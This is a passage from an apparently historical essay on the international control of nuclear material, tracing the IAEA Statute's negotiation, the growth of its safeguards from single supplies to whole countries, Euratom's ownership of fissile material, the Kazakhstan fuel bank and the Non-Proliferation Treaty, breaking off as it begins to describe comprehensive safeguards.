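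Three and a half weeks later the Soviet government dropped its demand that a ban on using nuclear weapons come first. It repeated Molotov's warning about power reactors, for the third time by its own count, and accepted an American suggestion that experts from the two countries study the problem. On 4 December the General Assembly unanimously endorsed the creation of an agency. On 18 July 1955 the Soviet Union agreed to join the negotiations on the agency's statute and offered the agency some uranium. The United States partly returned to the idea of a bank of nuclear material, which the Statute allows for.

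The agency never became a bank for nuclear material, and it hardly acted as a clearing house either, partly because many members of the US Congress preferred that the United States supply other countries directly. The United States could then choose the recipients, apply its own safeguards and keep the material away from the Soviet Union and its allies. By the end of 1959 it had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries.

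Demand also fell far short of what Eisenhower had expected. He had told the UN that peaceful atomic power was "here--now--today", but it had to wait until the 1960s. In *Looking back* (1987), Fischer recalled that there was a glut of nuclear material by the time the agency opened in 1957, so a store would have had few customers. The agency had also lost its expected role as a clearing house for information, because a 1955 UN conference in Geneva had already made public almost everything about nuclear technology except enrichment and bomb-making.

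### The pledges and the arsenals

The United States pledged the agency 5,000 kg of uranium-235, plus an amount matching the other contributions. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kg and Britain 20 kg.

These pledges were far from equal. Equal contributions would have favoured the United States, but it had offered 100 times as much as the Soviet Union, while Fischer's figures for 1952 give it only 24 times as many warheads. If warheads are a fair guide to stocks of fissile material, contributions at a ratio of 100 to 1 would have slightly reduced the American lead.

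The amounts were too small for this to matter. The American pledge was equivalent to 200 bombs at 25 kg of uranium-235 each, the IAEA's later figure for highly enriched uranium. Even that overstates the pledge, because most people assumed that the United States would supply mainly low enriched uranium. The Soviet material was all low enriched, for which the significant quantity is 75 kg of uranium-235, so the Soviet Union had offered less than one significant quantity.

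The American arsenal grew from 1,200 warheads in 1952 to 18,700 in 1960, an average of nearly 2,200 a year, while the Soviet arsenal grew from 50 to 1,700. Assuming 25 kg of nuclear material per warhead, the entire American pledge to the pool equaled about five weeks of the American arsenal's growth.

### A technical fix for a political problem

Fischer calls the pool a "technical fix" and argues that no such fix could have forced the American and Soviet governments to shrink their arsenals before they had decided to do so. The Soviet Union would not give up much of its nuclear material while it was still scarce and precious. Within a decade, highly enriched uranium was so plentiful that scarcity no longer did much to limit the arms race.

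Eisenhower's next proposal met the same obstacle. In January 1957 the United States suggested that countries stop making fissile material for weapons and put future production to peaceful use under international inspection. In the example above, this would have frozen the stocks at 100 and 30. *We can't go on the way we are* (Burr, 2010), a collection of declassified documents, shows that Moscow saw the proposal as a way to preserve the American lead. Semyon Tsarapkin, a Soviet ambassador, asked why his government should accept when the United States had been producing for five years longer. American officers also objected. In 1956 Admiral Arthur Radford, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, complained that the country would have to revise all its war plans. Burr noted that Pakistan, which feared it lagged behind India, was obstructing talks on a similar treaty in 2010.

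The two governments decided to cut their arsenals at the end of the Cold War, and an international store then became more useful. By 1997, Fischer reports, the United States had started placing surplus fissile material under IAEA supervision to show that it would not go back into weapons, and Russia had agreed to do the same eventually. Eisenhower had hoped that the pool would help bring about such a decision by giving the two sides something modest to do together. Fischer's account offers some support for this hope. He sees the agreement to create the IAEA as part of the first major thaw between Moscow and Washington after the war, and says that from 1963 the two governments kept most of their quarrels out of the agency's meetings. None of this required the pool, which by then had no prospect of reducing either arsenal.

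Other critics think the proposal did harm. The British writer Leonard Beaton, quoted in Sokolski's *Early International Nuclear Controls*, called it "one of the most inexplicable political fantasies in history", because the countries that had the bomb were spreading the industry needed to make it. Sokolski, much like Ozga, attributes this to the American preoccupation with a large Soviet stockpile. According to NuclearPolicy101, the exchange of technology later assisted the weapons efforts of nine governments, including India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea.

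Fischer defends the policy on the ground that secrecy could slow the spread of nuclear technology but not stop it. In his view, the United States could either keep patching gaps in secrecy or take the lead in attaching controls to what other countries would get anyway, and no other government wanted to lead. John Hall of the AEC made a related point in 1956, when American officials worried that effective safeguards might prove impossible. He argued that if the United States withdrew, suppliers who cared less about diversion would take its place.

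This is a good argument for sharing technology under controls, but a weaker defence of what the United States did in the 1950s, because it was promoting reactors before any international system of controls existed. Fischer himself writes that the IAEA had no safeguards in 1957 or for several years afterwards. If secrecy could at least slow the spread, a few more years of it might have given negotiators time to agree on safeguards first. But they might equally have continued to disagree, as they had since 1946.

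### The fuel bank in Kazakhstan

The IAEA now owns a much more modest version of Eisenhower's pool. Its board approved a reserve of low enriched uranium in December 2010, and the store opened in August 2017 at the Ulba Metallurgical Plant in Oskemen, eastern Kazakhstan. It can hold 90 tonnes of uranium enriched to no more than 4.95 per cent, roughly enough for the core of one 1,000-megawatt power reactor. That amount contains at most about 4,500 kg of uranium-235, a little less than the United States pledged in the 1950s.

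The agency bought this uranium commercially, with voluntary contributions from governments and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. No country gave up any weapons material. The bank is meant to reassure countries that they can rely on imported fuel without building their own enrichment plants.

A country can buy from the bank only when the fuel supply to its power reactors has been interrupted and it cannot get fuel on the market or from another government. It must have comprehensive safeguards in force, the IAEA must have found no diversion, and the agency's board must have no unresolved safeguards issue about the country before it. The buyer pays the market price in advance so that the agency can replace what it sells. It may use the uranium only as fuel for power reactors, and may not enrich it further, reprocess it or pass it on without the agency's consent. The restriction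 on reprocessing addresses the plutonium problem that Molotov raised in 1954, though the IAEA still depends on its inspectors to detect a violation.

The French company Orano and Kazakhstan's state company Kazatomprom filled the bank in October and December 2019. No country drew on it in its first five years, perhaps only because the commercial market was working. It is hard to tell whether the bank has persuaded any government not to build an enrichment plant.

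## What the IAEA Statute kept from 1946 and what it left out

After Eisenhower's speech, governments had to settle what the new agency could demand of its members, the question on which the talks of 1946 to 1948 had failed. They settled it in the IAEA's Statute, a treaty that 81 governments approved in New York on 23 October 1956 and that took effect the following July. Article II gives the agency the tasks of spreading the peaceful use of atomic energy and ensuring, "so far as it is able", that nobody uses its help to further a military purpose.

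The table compares the Statute with the authority that the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, Baruch's speech and the UN Plan described between them.

| Function | The authority proposed in 1946–1948 | The IAEA under its Statute |
|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Owns all fissile material, and uranium and thorium once mined | Owns or stores only what members choose to provide (IX) |
| Operation of plants | Runs all enrichment, reprocessing and plutonium-producing reactors | May acquire plants if others are inadequate or the terms are poor (III.A.7); has no monopoly |
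| Licensing | Licenses the safer activities, sets production quotas | Licenses nothing; reviews designs where safeguards apply (XII.A.1) |
| Inspection | Covers all nuclear activity, mostly through the authority's own work | Covers agency projects, and other work at governments' request (III.A.5, XII.A) |
| Search for hidden work | Surveys for ore; may search factories, military sites and ships | No general power to search |
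| Plutonium | Belongs to the authority from the start | States deposit what exceeds their peaceful needs (XII.A.5) |
| Sanctions | Penalties fixed in advance for five offences | Ends aid, asks for material back, suspends membership, reports to the UN (XII.C, XIX.B) |
| Veto | None over punishment for atomic violations | None in the agency; full veto in the Security Council (III.B.4) |
| Duties of the nuclear powers | Stop making bombs and dispose of existing ones once control works | Same as any other member |

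Negotiators had removed some of the authority's ownership rights before the Americans gave up the idea of international ownership. Goldschmidt (2006), a French chemist who took part in both sets of negotiations, recalled in *When the IAEA was born* that delegates spent many meetings in 1947 on who would own ore still in the ground. Belgium and Brazil won agreement that producing countries would own the ore until it was mined.

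A few ideas from 1946 survived. The consultants had wanted an agency that did useful work as well as policing, and the IAEA trains scientists, sets safety standards and circulates information. Article IX.H keeps their idea of spreading stocks around the world by forbidding the agency to concentrate large amounts of fissile material in one country or region. *Atoms for Peace* (Bechhoefer and Stein, 1957), by two men who had advised the American negotiators, suggested storing the material on an island, where the staff could dump it into the sea if anyone tried to take it. The article on staff specifies that "staff" includes guards. The rules on storage and guards had little to apply to until the fuel bank in Kazakhstan opened in 2017.

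### Joining without inspection

British officials gave the State Department the first full draft of the statute in December 1954. Early in 1955 the United States, Britain, France and Canada began negotiating in Washington with the uranium producers Australia, South Africa, Belgium and, later, Portugal. The eight meant to finish the text and found the agency before inviting anyone else. Fischer compares the agency they planned to an international version of the AEC. It would have bought and resold fuel and equipment, under a General Manager and a board of 16 states.

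Ratifying the Statute does not put any of a member's plants under inspection. Joining creates one legal duty, to pay a share of the costs, and Fischer notes that this was still true forty years later. Bechhoefer and Stein add a loose undertaking in Article VIII to share whatever information the member itself thinks helpful.

Safeguards begin only with a further agreement. A country that wants help with a reactor, for example, can propose an agency project under Article XI. The agency's Board of Governors considers whether the project is useful, feasible and safe. If the Board approves it, the country signs an agreement promising not to use the help for any military purpose and accepting the safeguards it lists. Under Article III.A.5, a supplier and a buyer can also ask the agency to safeguard their deal, and a government can ask for safeguards on any of its nuclear work.

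At the New York conference, Thailand proposed letting a state volunteer for safeguards, and Fischer thinks the Americans were obviously behind the proposal. Some delegates found it naive because they could not imagine a government imposing safeguards on itself. The committee that edited the text did not specify who would pay for these safeguards. The Thai clause later became a legal basis for safeguards on whole countries.

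A country with its own uranium and engineers, or with a supplier that required no safeguards, could stay outside the system. In 1954 the Soviet delegate Andrei Vyshinsky asked whether countries would need the agency's approval to transfer fissile material. Lodge replied that any state could send it to another without the agency's consent, unless it was meant for an agency project. The consultants of 1946 had proposed almost the reverse, a ban on any dangerous activity outside the authority's control. Bechhoefer and Stein warned that if the United States, Britain or the Soviet Union supplied other countries under lighter safeguards, the agency could fail completely in one of its main aims.

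The negotiators assumed that scarce uranium would draw countries to the agency. According to Fischer, they expected members to compete for seats on the Board and to turn to the agency for fuel and the latest technology, but few did. The agency supplied power reactors through its own projects only twice, to Mexico and Yugoslavia, whose governments wanted to distance themselves on paper from the real supplier. The agency's part was a formality, as the equipment went straight from the manufacturer to the buyer. Because Article XI made the agency's help the main reason to accept inspection, weak demand for that help meant there was little for the agency to inspect.

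### Who would submit to inspection

Ozga found in British and American files that both governments had liked the much broader idea of giving the agency control over all nuclear projects in countries without nuclear weapons. This would have restored much of the coverage planned in 1946 while exempting Britain and the United States. They dropped it because they knew other countries would reject the inequality. With Canada, they also considered requiring countries that received aid to promise not to make weapons. They abandoned that idea too, partly because they expected the French to complain of double standards. Checking the promise would also have meant looking for secret work, which they thought too intrusive for an agency concerned with peaceful uses.

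The United States and Britain were willing to accept only limited safeguards on their own civil work, as a gesture. The United States did not intend to accept serious inspection even of its civil programme, and Britain's civil and military programmes were fully integrated, so anyone inspecting one would also have seen the other. State Department officials argued that other countries would accept controls more readily if the United States accepted some too, but nobody pursued this.

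Canada had the least developed programme of the three and worried most about equal treatment. It wanted to protect its uranium industry and rejected safeguards on uranium unless they applied to everyone. It also warned its partners against letting the agency interfere in matters that belonged to governments.

In 1946 the United States had offered to put its plants under the same authority as everyone else's, though on its own timetable. The Statute instead tied safeguards to aid, so the countries with weapons, which did not need aid, could avoid safeguards. At the New York conference, several developing countries called this arrangement neo-colonialism.

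Their leading spokesman was Homi Bhabha, the physicist who represented India. He argued that safeguards on natural uranium would divide the world in two. Countries without their own uranium would be under constant control in industry, the only field open to them. Countries with military programmes would have uncontrolled material that they could switch to civil use, and they could protect their industrial secrets.

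Bhabha also argued that all nuclear aid was potentially military aid, because it freed a country's own resources for weapons. For example, a country might run its power station on safeguarded fuel from the agency and use its own uranium to make plutonium for bombs. Article II would not forbid this, since the agency's fuel would never leave the power station. Bhabha concluded that strict safeguards were an illusion, but it is at least as reasonable to conclude that they could work if they covered all of a country's uranium, because inspectors would then notice the switch. He partly addressed the problem by proposing that the agency help only countries that had no programme for nuclear explosives or radiological weapons. That condition would have applied to a whole country, while the safeguards would have covered only the plants that received help.

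France and India also wanted the conference to define "military purpose". India suggested limiting it to making, testing or using nuclear and radiological weapons. Both withdrew their proposals, and the Statute does not define the term. Bechhoefer and Stein approved of the omission, since a narrow definition might have let a country use the agency's help to build a nuclear submarine.

The complaint about unequal treatment returned in 1967. According to the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, Japan and the European Community's members without nuclear weapons objected that the planned Non-Proliferation Treaty would require only states without such weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear work. The United States later accepted safeguards on its own territory under an agreement that took effect in 1980.

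### Access at all times to all places

The Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Brazil and India joined the original eight in Washington between 27 February and 18 April 1956. Goldschmidt found the Soviet delegates conciliatory, although Fischer notes that they generally tried to limit the agency's responsibilities and budget. The Americans proposed detailed safeguards based on those in their own supply agreements, and these became Article XII.

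The Statute gives inspectors broad rights. They "shall have access at all times to all places and data", and to anyone whose job involves safeguarded material, equipment or facilities, as needed to account for the material and check that the country is keeping its promises. The country must keep operating records and send reports. The agency can also review the design of a reactor and the method of reprocessing its fuel. Bechhoefer and Stein called these "truly unprecedented inspection powers".

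India got the negotiators to add a limit in the sentence introducing the list. The agency has these rights only "to the extent relevant to the project or arrangement". If a country has three reactors and the agency has supplied fuel for one, inspectors can enter that reactor at any hour, question its operators, count the fuel and follow the plutonium to the reprocessing plant. They have no right to visit the other two reactors, or to check whether there is a fourth. The UN Plan would have opened all of them to inspectors.

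Each country also negotiates its own agreement listing the safeguards that will apply. Bechhoefer and Stein asked what would happen if an agreement listed weaker safeguards than those in Article XII. They saw some grounds for thinking the agency could still enforce the full set, but they also thought the negotiators might have spelled out the safeguards only so that countries would know what to expect.

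India tried to postpone all discussion of safeguards until the agency was ready to sign agreements. It also tried to exempt natural uranium, which it planned to use in its CIRUS reactor. France also opposed safeguards on natural uranium. Fischer attributes French reluctance to resentment of American attempts to keep France from getting the bomb. The conference kept natural uranium under safeguards, but only where countries used or produced it in agency projects.

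The New York conference ran for about a month, and safeguards took up roughly half of the debates. Any amendment needed a two-thirds majority, which protected most of the Washington text. Poland, supported by the Soviet Union, India, Mexico and others, wanted the obligations in the Statute to give way to the sovereign rights of states, but the conference refused. Article III.D requires the agency to observe sovereign rights, but subject to the Statute and to the agreements that countries sign.

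Switzerland had more success with narrower changes. A country's own officials may accompany the inspectors if this causes no delay, and inspectors may not disclose industrial secrets. The agency may reject a reactor's design only if the design would further a military purpose, breach health and safety standards or make safeguards ineffective. Ozga argues that this last change removed an important function of the UN Plan, since the agency could no longer consider how a plant would affect regional security. The Board can still refuse to help with a project, and Article XI lets it consider any relevant matter, but it has no say over a plant that a country builds without its help.

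The Statute covered less than the periodic inspection that the Soviet Union had offered in 1947 and the Western majority had rejected, but it gave inspectors stronger rights inside the plants they could enter.

### The Board of Governors and the return of the veto

The Statute concentrates power in the Board of Governors, which approves safeguards agreements, appoints inspectors and judges whether a country has complied. The General Conference, where every member has a vote, can return the budget to the Board but cannot change it. Fischer calls this division unique, since in most UN agencies the conference of all members has the final say.

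Governments therefore fought over seats on the Board. The eight-nation draft gave five seats to the leading contributors of aid and fissile material, had eight uranium producers share another five, and left six for election. Goldschmidt's *Les origines de l'Agence internationale de l'énergie atomique* describes the Board's composition as the hardest question of the Washington talks. The uranium producers would not compromise, even though their output was still secret, while India and the Soviet Union wanted members from every region. Diplomats were still working on the Board's composition after the Washington conference closed.

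India's delegation came up with the formula for the Board's membership. The five countries "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy", which everyone took to be the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada, would keep their seats as long as they kept that rank. The most advanced country in each region without one of the five would also have a seat. A few rotating seats and ten elected members brought the Board to 23. It now has 35 members but follows the same principle.

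Each member of the IAEA's Board has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. No government can veto a finding that a country has broken its agreement. This was part of what Baruch had wanted in 1946, but his concern was to prevent vetoes over punishment, which the Board's voting rule does not do.

Under Article XII.C, inspectors report a violation to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board. If the Board agrees, it calls on the country to correct the violation and reports the case to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. If the country does not comply within "a reasonable time", the Board can cut off aid and ask for the return of material and equipment. Bechhoefer and Stein pointed out that recovering misused material would depend on the cooperation of the country that had misused it. The General Conference can also suspend a member, but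 only for persistent violations and by a two-thirds vote.

Only the Security Council can go further, and each of its five permanent members can veto a decision to act. The Soviet Union had proposed the requirement in Article III.B.4 that the agency report matters of peace and security to the Council. It would have preferred to make the agency directly responsible to the Council, where it could use its veto if Western governments used their majority in the agency against it. The United States, Britain and others wanted to keep the agency away from UN disputes over colonialism and South Africa. The two sides compromised on an independent agency that reports to the General Assembly every year and to the Security Council when security is at stake.

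Fischer remarks that this gave the Soviet Union the veto that Baruch had tried to prevent. A country that breaks its agreement can escape compulsory sanctions if just one of the five permanent members of the Security Council vetoes them. The process may also be slow, because the Statute sets no deadline for any step.

Removing the veto might have made little difference to the great powers, since enforcing an agreement against them risked nuclear war. It would have mattered more for smaller countries, which other states could punish at a tolerable risk if no permanent member blocked them.

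### The fight over surplus plutonium

Article XII.A.5, a clause on plutonium, was the closest the Statute came to international custody. In the twelve-nation draft, the agency could decide what happened to all the fissile material that safeguarded plants produced or recovered, and could require countries to deposit it with the agency, except for what it let them keep for specified peaceful purposes. The American negotiators considered this essential, partly because it would stop countries from stockpiling plutonium that they could quickly turn into weapons.

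Bhabha said he would give way on this point least of all. Under the draft, safeguards on nuclear material extended to whatever a reactor made from it, and then to whatever was made from that. A country like India, which had its own uranium and wanted help only to get started, might never be free of them. If it came to depend on nuclear electricity, an agency that controlled its plutonium would have power over its whole economy. Bhabha objected to giving "23 gentlemen in Vienna" this much power.

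American and Indian delegates negotiated throughout the conference, but the Americans conceded little. On 19 October, with a vote due, the Soviet Union sided with India. Goldschmidt, who led the French delegation, feared that the vote would end in deadlock or a narrow American win. He and August Lindt of Switzerland proposed a compromise, and the Americans asked for 48 hours to consider it. Dulles and Strauss discussed it through Sunday 21 October, while the Canadians urged them to accept and the British leaned towards refusing. That night the three governments accepted the compromise. India then accepted too and dropped its proposal to deny help to countries with military programmes. The conference adopted Article XII unanimously the next day.

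Under the compromise, a country can keep the plutonium it needs for research and for reactors it has built or is building, subject to continuing safeguards. The agency can require it to deposit only the excess, "in order to prevent stockpiling", and must return the deposit promptly when the country wants it for the same uses. The amount a country can keep therefore depends on its own plans, whereas in the earlier draft the agency would have decided it.

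Bechhoefer and Stein called the solution ingenious and did not expect the agency to lose much by it. With the technology of 1957, a country could do little with plutonium, so it would have to deposit most of it. But the exception lets a country keep more plutonium if it plans a larger reactor. A country building a reactor that needs 1,000 kg of plutonium for its first load of fuel can keep everything it makes until it has that much, which is 125 significant quantities. A natural-uranium reactor that makes 27 kg a year would take 37 years to produce it. The material would be under safeguards all that time, but in the country's own stores, where the government could seize it.

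The agency has never required a country to deposit plutonium. At first there was little to collect, because few agency projects involved significant plants or amounts of material. Later, the safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the deposit clause out.

Suppliers could have taken custody of the plutonium themselves, as the Soviet Union did. It applied no safeguards to the reactors it exported, but it required buyers to return their used fuel, which kept the plutonium out of their hands. The United States gave up its option to buy back surplus plutonium from its customers. Ozga reports that, with no international authority to take the material, the United States did not want to store the whole world's plutonium.

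The idea of an international buyer returned in Pugwash's *Control of Peaceful Uses of Atomic Energy with particular reference to non-proliferation* (1968), a programme for a meeting of scientists concerned with arms control. One item was an agreement among reactor-exporting countries to sell only to customers who promised to sell all their plutonium to an international organisation, with arrangements for buying it back.

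The IAEA made the most serious attempt to revive the deposit clause. From 1978 to 1982 it convened a group of government experts on International Plutonium Storage, a scheme under which countries would place surplus plutonium in stores supervised by the agency. The experts could not agree on how a country would get its plutonium back. Some governments wanted the agency to release it when the owner declared a peaceful use, while others wanted the agency to examine that use first and check it afterwards. The group ended with alternative schemes, and the agency never set up the system. Bhabha and the Americans had essentially the same dispute in 1956, over whether a country or the agency decides how much plutonium the country needs.

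### What Euratom owns

Six west European countries did give an international body title to their fissile material. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed the treaty creating the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in March 1957, five months after the New York conference. The United States encouraged them to include inspection rights like those it had proposed for the IAEA, and Article 81 gives inspectors access at all times to all places, data and persons. Article 80 has a clause on depositing surplus material.

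Article 86 of the Euratom Treaty goes further than the IAEA Statute. It makes the Community the owner of all fissile material under Euratom's safeguards, whether a member state, a company or a person produced or imported it. Legally, this comes close to the ownership that the consultants proposed in 1946.

Article 87 of the Euratom Treaty then gives most of the usual rights of an owner to whoever lawfully holds the material. The holder has an unlimited right to use and consume it, subject to the treaty's rules on safeguards, supply and health protection. Euratom does not run the power stations or choose their designs, and a company does not need its consent as owner to load fuel into a reactor. A Community supply agency has the exclusive right to sign contracts for nuclear material, but since 1960 it has let users and suppliers negotiate their own terms and then send it the contract.

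Article 84 exempts material intended for defence, so the Community's ownership did not extend to the French bomb programme, which carried out its first test in 1960. The Atomic Development Authority would have owned fissile material to prevent such programmes.

Euratom has more power over companies than the IAEA does. If a company breaks the safeguards rules, the European Commission can order it to surrender its nuclear material, and national authorities must enforce the order. The IAEA can only call for the return of what it or a member supplied. But the Commission's power comes from Article 83 of the Euratom Treaty, which deals with safeguards, and would be the same if the companies owned the material outright.

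Euratom's title to fissile material gives it none of the powers over plant design and output that defenders of international ownership argued for in the 1940s. Britain, which had joined in 1973, finished leaving Euratom at the end of 2020, and the Community's title to the fissile material there passed to the companies and public bodies that already held it. The material included one of the world's largest stocks of civil plutonium, and none of it had to be moved.

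## How safeguards grew from single supplies to whole countries

IAEA inspectors could enter a plant only if its government had agreed to safeguards there, and in the agency's first years almost no government had. Meanwhile, the United States, whose president had proposed the agency, was supplying reactors and fuel to other countries without going through the agency.

### Bilateral deals and the competition for customers

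Congress opened this route with the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The Act let the AEC send reactors and nuclear material abroad once the receiving government had signed an agreement for cooperation, which had to include a promise not to use them for weapons or any other military purpose. American negotiators began offering these agreements that autumn, while the Soviet Union was still hesitating over Eisenhower's agency. They meant the safeguards in the agreements to serve as a model for the agency's own. Britain and Canada followed. By the end of 1959, 42 countries had signed with the United States. They could get what they needed there and had little reason to apply to the agency in Vienna.

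According to Ozga, the early American agreements required the recipient to keep records and let American inspectors visit at any time. The United States could limit the amount and enrichment of the fuel, approve the reactor's design and decide where the used fuel went for reprocessing. It did not export enrichment or reprocessing technology. These powers came closer to the management planned in 1946 than most of the IAEA Statute did, but only one supplier held them.

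Competition between suppliers soon weakened safeguards. Britain sold power reactors to Italy and Japan without requiring safeguards on the natural uranium that fuelled them. The United States had at first kept most of its exported fuel below 20 per cent enrichment, but the British had no such limit, and American officials thought this put their industry at a disadvantage. In 1958 the AEC dropped the limit. American companies could then export uranium enriched to as much as 90 per cent, with up to 8 kg in the core of certain reactors.

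The AEC also considered keeping ownership of the fuel it sent abroad by leasing it, but soon came to prefer selling because leasing cost the supplier more. Its staff saw some psychological advantage in American ownership but thought it unnecessary, since the material would be under safeguards either way. The consultants of 1946 had argued that inspection would not be enough without ownership.

Canada's dealings with India show how much a buyer could gain from competition among suppliers. In April 1956 Canada agreed to supply the CIRUS research reactor and half of its first load of fuel. It asked for safeguards on the fuel, but Indian officials replied that their country's word was enough and hinted that they might turn to the Soviet Union. Canada also feared that France or Belgium would supply fuel without conditions, so it stopped pressing. The United States provided the reactor's heavy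 water, also without safeguards. India later used plutonium from CIRUS in its 1974 nuclear test.

The IAEA's largest loss came in western Europe, the only region outside North America and the Soviet Union that was planning to use nuclear power on a large scale. In 1958 the United States negotiated an agreement to help Euratom's members build 1,000 megawatts of nuclear power by the end of 1963, with Euratom applying the safeguards itself. Sterling Cole, who had left Congress to become the IAEA's first Director General, sent angry telegrams to Strauss and Eisenhower. Fischer quotes Robert McKinney, the American governor on the agency's Board, as warning that without a compromise "we might just as well consider the IAEA finished".

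Strauss took Cole's side, but the State Department and Eisenhower went ahead with the Euratom agreement. They wanted a strong western Europe with West Germany firmly bound to it, and they could point out that Euratom already had a working safeguards system while the IAEA had none. The agreement kept IAEA inspectors out of most of western Europe until 1978. Fischer thinks its worst effect was on the Soviet Union, which could no longer hope that the agency would watch the West German nuclear industry. Soviet delegates then had nothing to gain from strong safeguards and sided with India and other critics.

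### INFCIRC/26 and the first inspected reactors

The IAEA needed a request for nuclear supplies before it could build a safeguards system. Japan asked it for three tonnes of natural uranium for a research reactor, and Canada in effect donated the metal. Both governments wanted to put the Statute's safeguards into practice. The amount was less than a third of what the agency now counts as a significant quantity of natural uranium, but the Board argued over it for days in January 1959. India thought a simple promise from Japan would be enough. South Africa doubted that so little uranium justified any safeguards. Other members disliked giving the agency's staff broad discretion. The Board approved safeguards for this one reactor by 16 votes to 2, with 4 abstentions.

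To avoid repeating that debate for every shipment, the Board worked out standard rules, which it approved on 31 January 1961 as INFCIRC/26 (Information Circular 26). They applied only to reactors with a heat output of up to 100 megawatts, which in practice meant research and experimental reactors. Governments had to send reports twice a year, and inspectors could make at most six routine visits a year to the largest reactors. A 100-megawatt natural-uranium reactor can make about 27 kg of plutonium a year.

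Another gap in INFCIRC/26 was that it covered the plutonium a safeguarded reactor made, but not any more plutonium the owner made by putting that material into another reactor. Separate rules for inspectors, approved in June 1961, required at least a week's notice for an ordinary visit and let governments reject individual inspectors and choose their travel routes. The agency made its first inspection in 1962, at a small research reactor in Norway.

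The rules next had to cover larger reactors, because Canada and the United States were selling power reactors to India, and Britain was selling one to Japan, all above the 100-megawatt limit. In June 1963 the Soviet Union unexpectedly voted to extend the rules to reactors of any size. Its ambassador, Vassily Emelyanov, told the Board that his government had always regarded safeguards as the agency's most important task.

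Fischer thinks the main reason for the Soviet reversal was fear of West Germany's growing nuclear programme, which Ozga also mentions. Fischer also cites better relations with the United States after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 and the prospect of Chinese weapons aimed at the Soviet Union, which had helped China towards a bomb before the two governments fell out. The amended rules, approved in February 1964, required up to twelve reports a year, gave inspectors access to larger reactors at all times and extended safeguards to successive generations of plutonium.

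### INFCIRC/66 and the limits of following supplies

With both superpowers in favour, a working group rewrote the rules in about a year. The Board approved the new text, INFCIRC/66, in 1965, and extended it to reprocessing plants in 1966 and to fuel fabrication plants in 1968. Inspectors gained the right of access at all times to any reactor that held more than 60 effective kilograms of nuclear material, or that used or could make more than that in a year. A kilogram of plutonium counts as one effective kilogram, and a kilogram of uranium counts for less as its enrichment falls. Governments still tried to narrow this right. Japan argued that two announced visits and one unannounced visit a year would normally be enough.

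The United States now insisted that its partners accept IAEA inspectors in place of American ones, except in Euratom countries. Every partner but Japan objected at first, since they knew the American inspectors and feared that the agency might send someone from a hostile country. Most still depended on American fuel and gave way as their agreements came up for renewal. The change took years, and AEC inspectors were still making 52 inspections in five countries in 1969. The agency's own work grew quickly all the same:

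| | June 1964 | June 1970 |
|---|---|---|
| States with safeguards agreements | 11 | 32 |
| Reactors | 36 | 78 |
| Reprocessing and other fuel plants | none listed | 4 |

INFCIRC/66 safeguards still applied to particular supplies, so a country could keep other reactors that the agency did not inspect. If a plant handled both safeguarded and unsafeguarded fuel, inspectors had to use complicated formulas to work out how much of the product was under safeguards. Some supplies had no safeguards. In 1962 and 1963, South Africa and Israel told the agency about shipments of ten tonnes of South African uranium oxide to Israel, made with only a promise of peaceful use.

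It was also unclear whether the ban on military use covered nuclear explosions described as peaceful. Some governments hoped to use nuclear explosives for civil engineering, and India described its 1974 test as peaceful. In 1975 the agency persuaded Spain to confirm in an exchange of letters that its agreement ruled out every kind of nuclear explosive, and later agreements with countries outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty include this ban in their text. INFCIRC/66-type agreements still cover particular plants in India, Israel and Pakistan, which have never joined the treaty.

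### The Non-Proliferation Treaty

France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964. American officials worried that India, Israel, Sweden and Japan might be next, while the Soviet government worried most about West Germany. Ireland had been proposing a treaty at the UN since 1958. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted rival drafts in 1965. They submitted a joint draft in August 1967 but left the article on safeguards blank because they could not agree on it. The General Assembly endorsed the finished Non-Proliferation Treaty in June 1968, and it took effect on 5 March 1970.

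Under the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1967. They may not give nuclear weapons to others or help others make them, and they must negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. All other members promise never to acquire nuclear explosives and must accept IAEA safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear material. In return, the treaty recognises their right to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, including enrichment and reprocessing.

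Whole-country safeguards addressed much of Bhabha's objection that agency fuel would free a country's own uranium for bombs. Under the treaty, the country must declare that uranium too, and inspectors can check whether any is missing.

The hardest argument over inspection was again about Western Europe. Euratom's members wanted to keep inspecting themselves, and the first American draft would have allowed "equivalent" safeguards. The Soviet Union called this self-inspection. As one of its conditions for joining, West Germany also wanted inspectors to track the flow of nuclear material past agreed checkpoints instead of having free access to whole plants. The Soviet government had disliked this idea but accepted it to bring West Germany under control. Under the agreement between Euratom and the IAEA, signed in 1973, both bodies would inspect the same plants, with Euratom doing more of the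 work. It took effect in 1977, as did a similar agreement with Japan.

States without nuclear weapons complained that only their industries would face inspection. The United States and Britain promised to open their civil plants, except those connected with national security. The Soviet Union refused to do the same. The American and British offers did not limit anyone's weapons. India's delegate said that a "mere declaration of good intent" from the nuclear powers on disarmament was not a credible commitment, and India stayed out.

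Inspections under the treaty also cover less than its members promise. A country promises not to make a bomb by any means, but the safeguards article concerns the diversion of nuclear material from peaceful uses. In 1968 the lawyer Mason Willrich, whom Ozga quotes, observed that checking the whole promise would require access to every place suspected of weapons work. He thought many governments would reject a treaty that required such intrusive inspections.

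### How comprehensive safeguards work

In April 1970 the Board set up a committee, open to all the agency's members, to turn the treaty's safeguards article into a standard agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union pressed for wide access for inspectors, which their own plants would not have to grant, while the industrial countries without nuclear weapons wanted limits. Japan wanted the agency to check how a government controlled its nuclear material but not the government's figures, but the superpowers insisted on independent measurements. The committee finished in March 1971, and the Board approved its text as INFCIRC/153. Comprehensive safeguards agreements have followed it since.

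The IAEA's text defines the objective as "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence through the risk of early detection. VCDNP (2022), a Vienna research centre, defines diversion as using material for a purpose that the agreement prohibits, which under the treaty means explosives. INFCIRC/153 also covers diversion "for purposes unknown", so inspectors who find plutonium missing do not have to prove that it went into a bomb. The procedure is as follows:

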